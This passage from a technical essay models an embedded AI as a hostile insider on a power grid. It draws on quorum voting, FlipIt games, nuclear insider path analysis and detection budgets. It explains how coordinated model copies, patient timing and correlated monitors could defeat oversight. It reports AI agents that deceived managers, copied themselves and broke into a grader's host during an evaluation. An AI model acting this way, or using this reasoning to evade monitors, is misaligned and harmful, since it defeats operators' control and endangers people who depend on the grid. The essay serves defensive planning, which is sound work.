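All these limits count hostile components. If copies of one AI model run many nodes and act together, those nodes all become hostile at once, so f should be the size of the largest group of nodes that could defect together. This extends the theorems, though the idea is already in the generals proof, where three generals act out the parts of many imaginary ones but still count as only three. Similarly, a utility that spreads three AI models over its substations counts as having only three components, however many substations it has.

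For a utility with forty substations, the limits come out as follows.

| What has to keep working | Condition on the largest group, g | Largest group among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with unsigned messages | at least 3g + 1 nodes | 13 |
| Local averaging, all nodes linked, different lies to different neighbours | at least 3g + 1 nodes | 13 |
| A majority vote with signed messages | at least 2g + 1 nodes | 19 |
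| State estimation with one sensor at each substation | more than 2g sensors, at best | 19 |

To stay within the limit of 13, the utility needs at least four models, with ten substations each. If any two models might defect together, it needs seven. If it installs the same model everywhere, g is 40, and adding substations or copies does not help.

This result can also be used in the first view, whose extended formula needed some limit on the set A of permitted assignments. One candidate is a rule that no model may run more than 13 of the 40 substations. An optimiser could then look for the least damaging assignment among those that also preserve agreement.

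Deciding what counts as one group is the hard part, because two products with different names may share a base model, training data or sources of information. For committees of AI systems that approve infrastructure changes, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) recommends choosing members by how strongly their errors correlate in practice instead of just counting them. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) adds that even a varied committee can fail if all its members consult the same faulty evidence.

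### Misusing one's own equipment

One objection is that none of this stops a hostile node from misusing the equipment it runs. Lamport and colleagues state that agreement guarantees only that nodes use the same input, which may still be meaningless. Sundaram and Hadjicostis likewise note that nothing prevents a hostile node from misstating its own starting value.

In the nine-bus grid from the previous section, the nine substations can reach agreement despite two hostile ones, so an AI that runs two of them is within the tolerable share. Yet those two may be enough to shed 225 of the grid's 315 megawatts, even if the other seven agree on what happened. The theorems treat all nodes as equal, but some substations control more of the load than others.

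Defenders can reply that no node should be able to operate important equipment on its own. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running 3f + 1 AI modules in parallel to tolerate f faulty ones, preferably with different designs and from different vendors, and carrying out an action only after a quorum approves it. It cites the Space Shuttle, where four redundant computers could vote out one that disagreed, with a fifth as an independent backup.

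On a grid, this could mean a breaker that opens only when three of four modules sign the command. One hostile module can then neither open the breaker nor block a command. Two still can't open it, but by refusing to sign they can block every command, including those needed to restore power. Three control the breaker. Two may be enough to cause serious harm in an emergency, when refusing to reconnect a line does as much damage as cutting it.

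The reply also makes the scheme depend on the device that checks the signatures. Unless that device is simple and none of the AI systems can reprogram it, the quorum is only advisory. Voting takes time too. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge the delay and suggest ways to reduce it, but relays that must respond to a fault within a fraction of a second would probably have to stay outside the scheme and follow fixed local rules.

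### Committees of language models

Sign-off by quorum also depends on AI modules being able to agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* with a deliberately easy task. Each language-model agent in a group started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of those starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. With no traitors in the group, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and the smaller in 15.8 percent. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Mentioning in the instructions that traitors might exist cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

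When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a corrupted value. The rarity of corrupted values is less reassuring than it sounds, because the hostile agents were instructed to prevent agreement. An attacker seeking a particular bad outcome might behave differently. Both models were also small, at 8 and 14 billion parameters, and current models would probably do much better at the basic task.

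Stalling is a recurring weakness. Many of these systems appoint one agent as leader to propose an answer in each round, and *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that several hostile leaders in a row can cause long delays. It proposes doing without leaders.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports a tolerance well above the classic limits. It weights each agent's vote by its confidence and reports good performance with six out of seven agents faulty (85.7 percent). Lee, Yun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), object that this method relies on hostile agents to report their confidence honestly. They tested it with seven agents: four strong, two weaker, and one hostile agent that always claimed complete confidence. When all the agents could talk to one another, the strong agents' accuracy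 fell from 81 to 50 percent on maths problems and from 85 to 17 percent on commonsense questions, though the commonsense test used only 30 questions.

Lee and colleagues' own method adapts LeBlanc's rule. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to F of those that score lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. With this method, the strong agents' accuracy fell only slightly, ending at 78 percent in maths and 82 percent on the commonsense questions.

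The improvement depends on the kind of task. An agent can check a maths answer by working through the problem, so another agent gains little by lying confidently, but it cannot check a reading from a distant substation that way. If the reading is plausible, the agent needs another source to check it against, and the old limits apply again. A grid designer should also be wary of the approach in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which needs only 2f + 1 agents because it treats their errors as accidental.

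A committee can also approve a harmful action when none of its members is a traitor. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes several AI validators reviewing a request to give a software account wider powers. They all follow the voting rules and approve the request, although the change breaks a safety boundary. They may share a model, a prompt or a source of evidence, and so make the same mistake.

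He and Yu therefore add two quantities to f, the number of hostile validators. One, e, is the number of rule-following validators that might wrongly endorse the same bad action. The other, u, is the number whose support for a good action might be missing, perhaps because they time out or wrongly reject it. With N validators, it follows from these definitions that the number of signatures required, q, has to satisfy:

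`f + e < q ≤ N − f − u`

If a committee has seven validators, one of them hostile, and three of the others might make the same mistake, it needs at least five signatures and can still operate with one honest validator unavailable. If five might make the same mistake, it needs all seven signatures, which gives the hostile validator a veto over every decision. Extra validators help only if they don't share the mistake. Each additional copy of the same model probably adds one to the number of validators that might make the mistake as well as to the total, so the committee is no better off.

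## Third view: model a hidden insider limited by detection and timing

An AI system that can operate every asset on a grid may still have limited time to attack. Once its operators become suspicious, they can revoke its permissions and switch to manual fallback, running equipment by hand or with simple local devices. The third view therefore replaces the attack budget with the risk of detection, because each hostile step makes discovery more likely and discovery may end the attack.

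Security planners already think about disloyal employees this way. Their methods come mainly from computer security and nuclear plants, and a few recent papers extend them to AI.

### FlipIt, a game of unseen takeovers

Researchers at RSA, a security company that had itself suffered a stealthy attack, devised a game in which control changes hands unseen. In *FlipIt* (2013), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues have a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Each player has a button. Pressing it always gives that player control, but it costs something, and the other player doesn't see it happen. The only way to find out who held the resource is to press the button again. Each player's payoff is:

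`benefit = share of time in control − (cost per move × moves per unit of time)`

Suppose the resource is a server. The defender can rebuild it from a clean copy, which is as bad for the defender as losing control for one week. The attacker can break in, which is as bad for the attacker as losing control for a week and a half. Each player moves at regular intervals from a random starting date. With these values, which van Dijk and colleagues use as an illustration, neither player can gain by changing its own pace once the defender moves every 3 weeks and the attacker every 4.5 weeks.

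In any three-week gap between rebuilds, the attacker has a two-in-three chance of breaking in. When it does, it arrives at a random moment and holds the server for half the gap on average, so it has control for a third of the time overall. Its moves also cost one third, which leaves it with a benefit of zero. The defender has control for the other two thirds of the time and spends one third on rebuilding, which leaves it with a benefit of one third.

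If the defender rebuilds slightly more often than every three weeks, the attacker does best to give up, because each break-in yields less than a week and a half of control on average. The defender's benefit then rises to almost two thirds. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should design their moves to require few resources, and then move often.

If the attacker can learn a regular rebuild schedule, it can strike just after each rebuild and keep control most of the time. The defender can avoid this by spacing rebuilds at random, so that the date of the last one doesn't help the attacker predict the next. An AI system that plans a utility's maintenance would know the calendar, so the utility would have to schedule surprise inspections at random and arrange them where the AI cannot see.

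FlipIt suits an attacker who wants lasting control, which van Dijk and colleagues contrast with a one-time mission. A blackout has elements of both. Cutting the power takes a moment, but keeping it off means holding the equipment while crews try to take it back. FlipIt describes that struggle better than the initial outage. A grid also has many assets, and *FlipThem* extends the game from one resource to several.

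*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) fits the one-time mission more closely. Its attacker is already inside a network, at a place the defender doesn't know. The attacker moves step by step towards a critical asset, and the defender inspects parts of the network at random times. The attacker's payoff is the probability of reaching the asset before the next inspection.

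In a simplified case, a step takes eight hours on average, inspections come once a day on average, and an inspection always finds the intruder. The chance of completing four steps before the next inspection is (3/4)⁴, or 32 percent. Doubling the inspection rate cuts that chance to 13 percent. An AI system that already runs the critical asset has no steps to take, so it succeeds every time, however often anyone inspects.

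### An insider who can help either side

*Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, adds a third player, an insider, to FlipIt. The attacker learns of each defensive move only after a delay, as when a thief discovers that a stolen password has stopped working. The insider can shorten the delay by tipping off the attacker for payment, or lengthen it by putting extra protection around the target. The insider also receives a share of what the organisation earns, and so loses money when an attack succeeds.

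The defender moves first and decides how often to act. The insider then picks a side, and the attacker decides whether to attack. In one set of simulations, an insider with little power mostly betrayed the organisation, while a powerful one protected it. Without an insider, attacking became worthwhile once the defender's cost per move passed 7.6 units. With a powerful insider, that threshold rose to 14.2. The defender also did better when it knew that an insider existed.

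The exact thresholds are doubtful, because the payoff formula appears to undercount the attacker's time in control. The formula subtracts the attacker's average delay from the average gap between defensive moves. But the expected wait for the next defensive move doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened, so an attacker who has just learned of one move can still expect a full average gap before the next.

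The broad pattern is easier to believe, but it follows from an assumption that fits AI badly. The model uses a single number for both the insider's ability to influence the attack and its share of the earnings. A senior manager may well have plenty of both, but an AI system that runs a control room has a great deal of influence and no share of the earnings, so the result gives no reason to expect loyalty from it.

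### How nuclear facilities model insiders

In *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises nuclear operators that insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders: access to places, equipment and computer systems; authority to carry out operations and direct colleagues; and knowledge of the facility and its defences. These let them choose the most vulnerable target and the best moment to act. They can also spread a plan over a long period, for instance by committing one small act and waiting to see whether anyone reacts.

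The standard tool for outsiders is path analysis. A planner lists the obstacles on the way to a target and gives each one a chance of detecting the intruder and a time by which it delays them. An alarm helps only if the guards can arrive before the intruder has finished, so the calculation leaves out any detection that would come too late. If P₁ to P_J are the chances of detection at the points that still leave enough time, then:

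`P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − P_J)`

*Nuclear Security Risk Analysis* (Hawila and Chirayath, 2016) applied this approach to a hypothetical 5-megawatt research reactor whose guards need 75 seconds to respond. It modeled an outsider taking one route through a fence, a loading door, a vehicle gate and an inner door to reach a piece of equipment. The guards' chance of interrupting the outsider was 0.97, but it fell to 0.68 when an insider had disabled the locks on the loading door and the gate.

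The insider achieved this without hiding the intruder from any sensor. The chance of detection was still 80 percent at the door and 96 percent at the gate. But with both locks disabled, an intruder at the loading door needed only another 72 seconds on average, so an alarm there typically came three seconds too late. The example covers one route through an invented building, and the size of the drop depends on how close the original timing was.

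An AI system that operates a grid does not need to get past physical barriers to attack it. The IAEA warns that the idea of a path or timeline may not apply even to human insiders, because they can act over a long period and in no predictable order. It adds that someone with privileged access to computer systems might compromise physically separate assets remotely and at the same time. Delay may do little against a person with valid credentials, so for computer systems the guidance emphasizes prevention, detection and response.

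In *Extended Probabilistic Path Analysis to Evaluate Operational Strategies to Mitigate Insider Adversaries*, Durán and Wyss of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States adapt the method to insiders by modeling the timing of a theft as well as its route. They model whether the thief can finish before routine checks reveal the missing material. In one example, a daily check has only a 2 percent chance of detecting missing material.

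Thirty such checks can add up to a substantial chance of detection, but only if they are independent. Someone who overlooked a discrepancy yesterday is likely to overlook it again today. Durán and Wyss borrow a formula from studies of human error in nuclear power plants, in which each failure multiplies the next check's chance of success by a fixed factor. The table applies that formula to a plan that takes the full 30 days.

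| Dependence of each check on the last | Factor | Chance of detection within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 45% |
| Low | 0.95 | 27% |
| Moderate | 0.86 | 13% |
| High | 0.5 | 4% |
| Complete | 0 | 2% |

An automated monitor that applies the same test to the same kind of data every day probably belongs near the bottom of the table. If the monitor misses a pattern once, it will tend to miss that pattern every time. A utility that wants to catch a patient insider may therefore gain more from adding a second method of checking than from running the first one more often.

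### Turning detection risk into an attack budget

Unlike the interdiction model, none of these methods calculates the worst damage to a network. They can be combined with that model, though the combination below is an extension and not a published model.

As before, let x_k equal 1 if the attacker hits asset k. Let d_k be the chance that somebody notices the preparation for that attack in time to stop it. Suppose also that the attacker will not accept a total risk of detection above R. If the detections are independent, the attacker's plan must satisfy:

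`1 − Π (1 − d_k)^(x_k) ≤ R`

Taking logarithms turns this into:

`Σ w_k x_k ≤ T`, with `w_k = −ln(1 − d_k)` and `T = −ln(1 − R)`

This model keeps the earlier attack budget but changes how much of it each target uses. In Brown and colleagues' model, terrorists needed one person to attack a line and three to attack a substation. Here the amount depends on how closely the utility watches the asset, and the same software can solve the problem. The defender now raises that amount by improving detection instead of hardening assets.

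Yim, Kim and Suh (2015), in *Game Theoretic Modeling of Physical Protection System Design Encompassing Insider Threat Analysis*, did something similar for a single facility. They object that ordinary path analysis covers only the routes the modeller thought of and does not account for how an adversary would adapt to new defences. In their model, an insider and a defender play a leader-follower game based on travel times and the chances of escaping detection, and the defender chooses among security upgrades within a budget.

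The invented town can also illustrate the new budget. It needs 100 megawatts and has stations that can deliver 60, 50 and 40. Suppose an AI system runs only the 40-megawatt station. Human crews can make up for its loss, so the AI has to gain control of another station before it can do any harm. Each attempt carries a 20 percent risk of exposure. If the AI is exposed, the crews shut it out and nobody loses power.

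| Extra stations the AI tries to take | Chance of staying unnoticed | Load shed if it succeeds | Expected load shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 60 | 80% | 50 MW | 40 MW |
| 60 and 50 | 64% | 100 MW | 64 MW |

An AI that accepts at most a 30 percent risk tries for only one extra station, while one that cares only about expected damage tries for both. If better monitoring raises the risk to 40 percent per attempt, the cautious AI makes no attempt, and the expected loss from the other falls from 64 to 36 megawatts.

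But if the AI already runs all three stations, monitoring its preparations makes no difference, because it has nothing to prepare. Every d_k is zero, so access to the stations uses none of the detection budget, and the AI can black out the town before anyone has reason to suspect it. The detection budget limits how far an AI can extend its access set, but not what it does in one stroke with the access it already has.

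Waiting also carries little risk of detection. The IAEA's point about choosing the best moment applies to an AI that does its job faultlessly until demand peaks, because there is nothing to notice before then. Detection has more effect on slow harm, such as wearing out a transformer by running it too hot for weeks, and on attempts to stop crews from restoring power.

The value of R is also hard to justify. The IAEA expects a non-violent human insider to risk detection but probably not identification, and to stop if identification becomes likely. People have careers and freedom to lose, but it is unclear whether anything comparable would restrain an AI system. A careful planner might therefore set R at 1 and assume the bold attacker, in which case detection helps only if someone can act on it in time.

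### From employees to AI systems

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) ask how much of the practical knowledge about human insiders applies to AI. Martin is a former head of the UK's protective security authority, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as someone who abuses an organisation's trust in ways that could do harm, and argue that this definition also works for an AI system.

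Several of the characteristics they use to compare insiders correspond to terms in the models above. One is covertness: they expect AI insiders to be harder to catch than human ones, partly because an AI works faster and partly because its training data may include every known insider case. Another is access, which tends to grow over time as employees change jobs and keep their old permissions. An AI might speed this up by telling a manager that it can't do its work without wider access. Such a request would use very little of the detection budget because it looks like ordinary business.

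Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into those taken before an organisation trusts somebody and those taken after. Identity checks, criminal records and employment histories have no direct equivalent for AI, though the documents that developers publish about their models could serve as a kind of CV, and a public body could keep a record of models' past misconduct. Monitoring for unusual behaviour carries over more easily. Psychological testing does too in one respect, because a language model can be tested any number of times without getting tired.

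They acknowledge that little evidence supports all this. Many personnel security practices have a limited empirical basis, and the examples they give of AI insiders come largely from experiments. In one, a language model traded on an illicit tip and then hid its reasons from its manager. They caution that such behaviour need not involve intent in the human sense. Intent hardly matters for an interdiction model, since the load shed is the same either way, but it does matter for deterrence.

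*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, addresses the US government, which now runs AI models on classified networks. It finds that most official rules on insider risk define an insider as a person. Agencies may therefore monitor an employee but have no equivalent programme for an AI model with the same access.

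In one of their human cases, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network, denied the city administrative control over parts of it.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model under hostile conditions that resemble its actual job, monitoring it continuously, adding controls that would prevent harm even if testing and monitoring failed, and setting clear grounds for withdrawing its access. Their evidence that models might misuse access includes experiments in which models committed sabotage, copied themselves, or interfered with oversight. They acknowledge that a model that behaves this way in an adversarial test may not do so in deployment, although they also cite occasional anomalies in real use. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what an embedded AI could do than of how often it would do it.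 A worst-case attack model requires only evidence of what the AI could do, but deciding how much to spend on monitoring also requires an estimate of how often it would do it.

The memorandum goes further and calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. That is a reasonable argument for extending the rules to AI, but the claim is too strong for modeling the attacker, because copies of a model differ from employees in at least two ways that change the calculations.

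### Where copies of a model differ from employees

In FlipIt, a defender regains control by pressing a button. In one variant, patching a computer doesn't remove an intruder who used a previously unknown flaw, but reinstalling the software does. If an AI model is hostile because of its training, however, reinstalling the same model puts the attacker back in control.

Suppose the game deducts the value of three weeks of control from the defender's score for each reset, and one week from the attacker's score for each takeover. The game's formulas show that the defender then does best to reset every 18 weeks. The defender has control for a sixth of that time, or three weeks, so the deduction for the reset cancels the whole benefit. As the attacker's deduction falls towards zero, the best interval between resets grows without limit. Reinstalling a hostile model is the extreme case, in which the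 attacker regains control at once with no deduction, so the defender still takes the deduction for each reset but gets no control in return.

Whether a reset works therefore depends on when the trouble began. Martin and Mercer point out that an AI system may arrive with harmful tendencies or acquire them later, through new data, changes to its instructions that build up over time, or deliberate interference. Restoring an earlier version should help if the trouble began after installation, until the same cause recurs. When a model misbehaves, the utility may not know whether the problem was there from the start or developed later.

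Replacing the model with a different one or with human crews does correspond to pressing FlipIt's button. But it costs far more than a reinstallation, and van Dijk and colleagues' advice to move fast depends on moves being cheap. A utility could reduce the cost by keeping a second system and trained staff ready.

Programmes for human insiders also assume that most staff are loyal. The IAEA recommends a two-person rule for sensitive areas, under which two qualified people must be able to see each other and recognise an unauthorised act. It suggests rotating the pairs to prevent complacency. If one employee in a thousand is disloyal, independently of the others, both members of a randomly chosen pair will be disloyal about once in a million times. If the pair are two copies of one AI model and share whatever made one of them hostile, the figure is once in a thousand, the same as for a single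 copy, so neither adding a second copy nor rotating the copies helps.

The Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* reports that human insiders regularly work together in thefts outside the nuclear industry, and that protection is hardest when they do. The IAEA finds such plots difficult to evaluate because people with different access, authority and knowledge could combine in so many ways. It suggests testing the measures that make collusion harder, such as surveillance and dividing up access.

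With copies of one model, the worst combination is all of them, with their access sets combined. Whether copies would turn on their operators at the same time is an empirical question. If they would, many of the colleagues who might have noticed the attack are part of it. The chance of detection, d_k in the detection budget, should then count only people and systems that would not join the attack and can observe the grid without relying on the AI's reports. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another's work, much as employees watch their colleagues. This restores some of the two-person rule's value if the models fail independently.

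## Fourth view: worst-case models of embedded AI mislead planners

The three approaches so far all fail in the extreme case, where copies of one AI model already run the whole grid. A sceptic can argue that "embedded AI" simply means this case, and that a planner who starts from it will either spend money badly or give up.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest version of the scepticism behind this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reject the label of AI sceptics because they expect the technology to have profound effects. They do doubt that AI systems will take control away from people. They write about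 AI in general, so applying their arguments to attack models for grids goes beyond what they claim.

### When every plan scores the same

A three-stage model can rank defences only if the worst loss differs from one defence to another. Let D(a) be the load shed in the worst attack when the defender has chosen assignment a, and let L be the total load. If the modeller assumes that the attacker holds every node and coordinates perfectly, whatever the defender did beforehand, then:

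`D(a) = L for every a ∈ A`

Every assignment is now equally good, so a computer searching for the best one may return whichever it tried first. The modeller assumed the blackout that the model produces, but the result looks like a finding. A utility's board could take it as proof that no precaution is worth buying.

The problem, though, is the phrase "whatever the defender did beforehand", which a modeller can drop without adding an attack budget. Brown and colleagues examined the option of securing a ten-mile zone around each of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve's two storage sites. With those zones secured, three-quarters of the system's capacity survives any number of attacks on the rest. Planners can see from this result what the zones are worth, even though it assumes no attack budget.

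The equivalent for an embedded AI is to work out which assignments make total loss possible. In the invented town, total loss was possible only if the AI ran all three stations, and a utility would want to know that before it handed over the last one.

On some grids, total loss may be possible under every assignment the utility can afford. The planner can then count how many separate systems would have to turn hostile together to cause it. The worst case is a loss of 100 megawatts whether one AI model runs all three of the town's stations or three unrelated models run one each. But, as with the two-person rule, three models that fail independently are far less likely to turn hostile together than one is on its own. The planner can therefore rank the two arrangements, but only by using probabilities, as the sceptics wanted.

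Worst-case assumptions can also mislead when the loss is not total. In a study of border patrols near Yuma, Arizona, Brown and colleagues first assumed that an infiltrator could see every defence. The chance of detection was 4 percent with no improvements and 11 percent with two checkpoints, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors on up to 15 stretches of road. When they then tried one hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks, the chance was 60 percent. A planner who assumes that the adversary knows everything would see no benefit in hiding defences.

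They put little weight on the absolute percentages, and they expect infiltrators to catch on eventually. Still, a utility that assumes its AI is all-knowing might skip some cheap secret checks. That assumption is closer to the truth for an AI than for a border infiltrator, since the AI may book the crews and file the purchase orders.

### Likely harms and the worst one

Risk analysts usually weight a loss by its probability. As Brown and colleagues describe it, US Army doctrine rates each asset on four criteria, including the probability of an attack. Brown and colleagues' own models leave out that probability and vary the attacker's resources instead. The models therefore give full weight to the worst attack, even if it will almost certainly never happen, and none to the ordinary fault that happens every winter.

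Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does disastrous harm by acting against the intent of its developer or user, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative when its true probability might be zero and research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or 100 percent, and further measurements settled it. A 10 percent forecast of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the uncertainty is mostly about how events will unfold, and more observation won't remove much of it.

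Their main reason for doubt is that organisations give a system power over important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and it would never control anything critical. A utility would presumably want to see an AI system work reliably on less important tasks before letting it dispatch power stations.

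This works well against clumsy systems, but a patient insider would pass the same trials, because they reward good behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some deception has already appeared in leading models but regard it as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI to look for deception, and adding defences outside the model. The argument also assumes that organisations will be patient, an assumption that looked less safe by December 2026. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI adoption in critical US infrastructure is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

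Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, think the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. They argue that a truly general intelligence would question an instruction that had become absurd. Current language models can't do this and carry on with whatever plan they were given, so incidents that look like rebellion show the limits of the models' understanding.

If that is right, utilities should expect AI systems to blunder rather than attack. A blundering system can do serious damage, but it doesn't search the grid for the most harmful combination of lines, so the worst case in an attack model will overstate the harm. The philosophical claim seems weaker than this practical point, because a system could understand that its operators would object to a plan and carry it out anyway.

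In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that rogue AI will overthrow governments by force, and expects policymakers and national security professionals to dismiss such stories. He would rather safety advocates focused on nearer dangers from poorly controlled AI, partly because many of the remedies are the same. A blackout is a much smaller event than the overthrow of a government, so doubts about a takeover don't show that a blackout is unlikely. But policymakers may also dismiss a planner who opens with total loss.

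Some invented numbers show what is at stake in the choice of method. Suppose an AI runs all three of the town's stations, and the town needs 100 megawatts around the clock. Twice a year, a software fault takes out the largest station for five hours and the town sheds 10 megawatts, a loss of 100 megawatt-hours a year. A deliberate attack by the AI would black out the whole town for 50 hours, a loss of 5,000 megawatt-hours. The town can afford one of three measures, all at the same price:

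- software testing that prevents the faults
- a device that blocks the attack but does nothing about faults
- a crew that can take over the largest station by hand within an hour, after a fault or an attack

The table gives the average loss each would prevent, in megawatt-hours a year, for three different chances of an attack in any one year.

| Measure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
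| Software testing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Device that blocks the attack | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Crew for manual fallback | 83 | 109 | 374 |

A planner who looks only at the worst case buys the device. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, that is a bad mistake, because the town gets a twentieth of the benefit that testing would have provided. If the chance is one in 10, testing is the wrong purchase. The crew is never a terrible choice, though it is the best one only in the middle column.

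Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no grounding, because there is neither a useful set of similar past events, as there is for car accidents, nor a precise model, as there is for poker. Forecasters are left with personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. This argument makes it hard to cite Narayanan and Kapoor for the claim that accidents are likelier than attacks and deserve the money. A utility can count past accidents, but it has no figure for attacks to compare with that count.

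Brown and colleagues also distrust the probabilities. They write that military planners have long experience of judging which plan an enemy will choose, but that civilian planners don't, and should prepare for what is possible instead of what "subjective assessments indicate is likely". Brown and colleagues therefore favor worst-case analysis, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

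The second conclusion seems the better guide to what to buy. Even a standard based on what is possible relies on judgments of likelihood. Brown and colleagues, for example, stop at ten simultaneous attacks because more would be hard to believe. A planner who refuses to make any such judgment has to assume an attacker who controls everything.

The attack model still helps the utility decide where to put what it buys. On a grid that meets the N−1 standard, no single failure causes load shedding, so a study of single faults gives no reason to station the crew at one plant over another. Brown and colleagues argue against relying on such studies because a system built to survive random failures may not survive an adversary who chooses which failures coincide.

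There is less disagreement about the measures themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor want to harden critical infrastructure because this protects against both misuse and misalignment. They recommend "least privilege", the principle of giving each user only the access its task requires, which in the first view's terms means a smaller access set. They also warn that when many applications rely on one AI model, a flaw in it affects them all. They prefer audits, monitoring, reversible actions and circuit breakers (automatic stops that trigger when a system crosses a safety threshold) to having a human approve every action, because the human tends to end up approving actions without checking them.

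### Acting through other machines

Most AI systems have little ability to act directly on physical objects. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Martin and Mercer count this as a significant difference between AI insiders and human ones, "at least for now". Such systems could do physical harm only through other equipment, and a sceptic can add that engineers design that equipment and can put limits on it.

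Martin and Mercer don't draw that conclusion. They regard the risk from AI insiders as already present and very likely to grow. Their example of the something else is an infrastructure control system, which an embedded AI already has. The lack of hands is a real obstacle for a chatbot, but for a system that dispatches power stations it is an obstacle only where the equipment can reject a command.

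The sceptics' most useful contribution to the modelling may be the point that equipment can be built to reject certain commands. The *Guide* argues that limits on an AI system's power should lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Suppose each of the town's stations has a local controller, beyond the AI's reach, that blocks any remote command to take output below half of capacity. An AI that runs all three stations can then reduce their output only to 30, 25 and 20 megawatts. The town loses 25 megawatts instead of 100, even though the attacker controls every node and coordinates perfectly. In the extended formula, the local controllers shrink Y_AI, the set of settings the AI can choose from.

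Such limits have drawbacks. At night, when the town might need only 60 megawatts, the same rule would force the stations to generate 75. The minimum therefore has to change with demand, and someone other than the AI has to adjust it. A station must also be able to shut down completely in a real emergency, so the local controller needs its own way to detect one.

Someone also has to install the limits. In 2025, the *Guide* described control without alignment (keeping an AI system in check without relying on its having the right goals) as possible and not particularly hard. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects far more rapid and dangerous progress, and in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* it disputes that control would be enough. In the summer of 2026, news emerged that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet during an evaluation and broken into Hugging Face,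 a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, maintain that known control methods would have prevented the break-in. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI would improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem and will stay feasible only with enough investment, but they still expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment. They are somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

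For a utility, the concession that OpenAI left out known protections matters more than the reassurance, because building these systems is OpenAI's business. A planner who relies on local controllers, least privilege or manual fallback should check that they exist and work before including them in a model.

Martin and Mercer add that the physical gap is shrinking as AI-enabled robots get better at acting on the world directly. Manual fallback assumes that the people at the station can do things the AI can't. If a utility later uses robots for maintenance and switching, and the same AI model runs them, the planner should count the robots as part of the access set instead of the crew.

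## The four approaches applied to one small grid

This invented grid is small enough to work through by hand. Its five substations serve loads of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 megawatts, for a total of 300. Tripping (disconnecting) a substation cuts off only its own customers.

Merrick and Parnell (2011) made a similar comparison for counterterrorism in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*. They applied several risk methods to the same examples of screening shipping containers for radioactive material, and concluded that estimating what an attacker will choose is a complex judgment, particularly because attackers adapt to defences.

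An outside attacker who can hit two substations hits the two largest, and the grid loses 180 megawatts of load. If the utility can harden two substations, it should harden those two. The attacker then hits the next two, which serve 60 and 40 megawatts, and the loss falls to 100 megawatts.

Protecting the targets of the worst attack works on this five-substation grid because the losses add up, although it was a mistake on the 48-bus test grid. Brown and colleagues describe a problem with the same structure, in which a city has a few teams to guard its subway stations and terrorists have a few teams to attack them. When each station has a fixed value, the defender can guard the most valuable stations first. The operator of the five-substation grid also has nothing to reroute, so the last stage of the standard model is unnecessary. Real networks are more complicated, but this simplification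 means that every difference between the results comes from what each approach assumes about the attacker.

### Who runs which substation

Suppose one AI model runs all five substations. It can drop the full 300 megawatts, and hardening against outsiders changes nothing.

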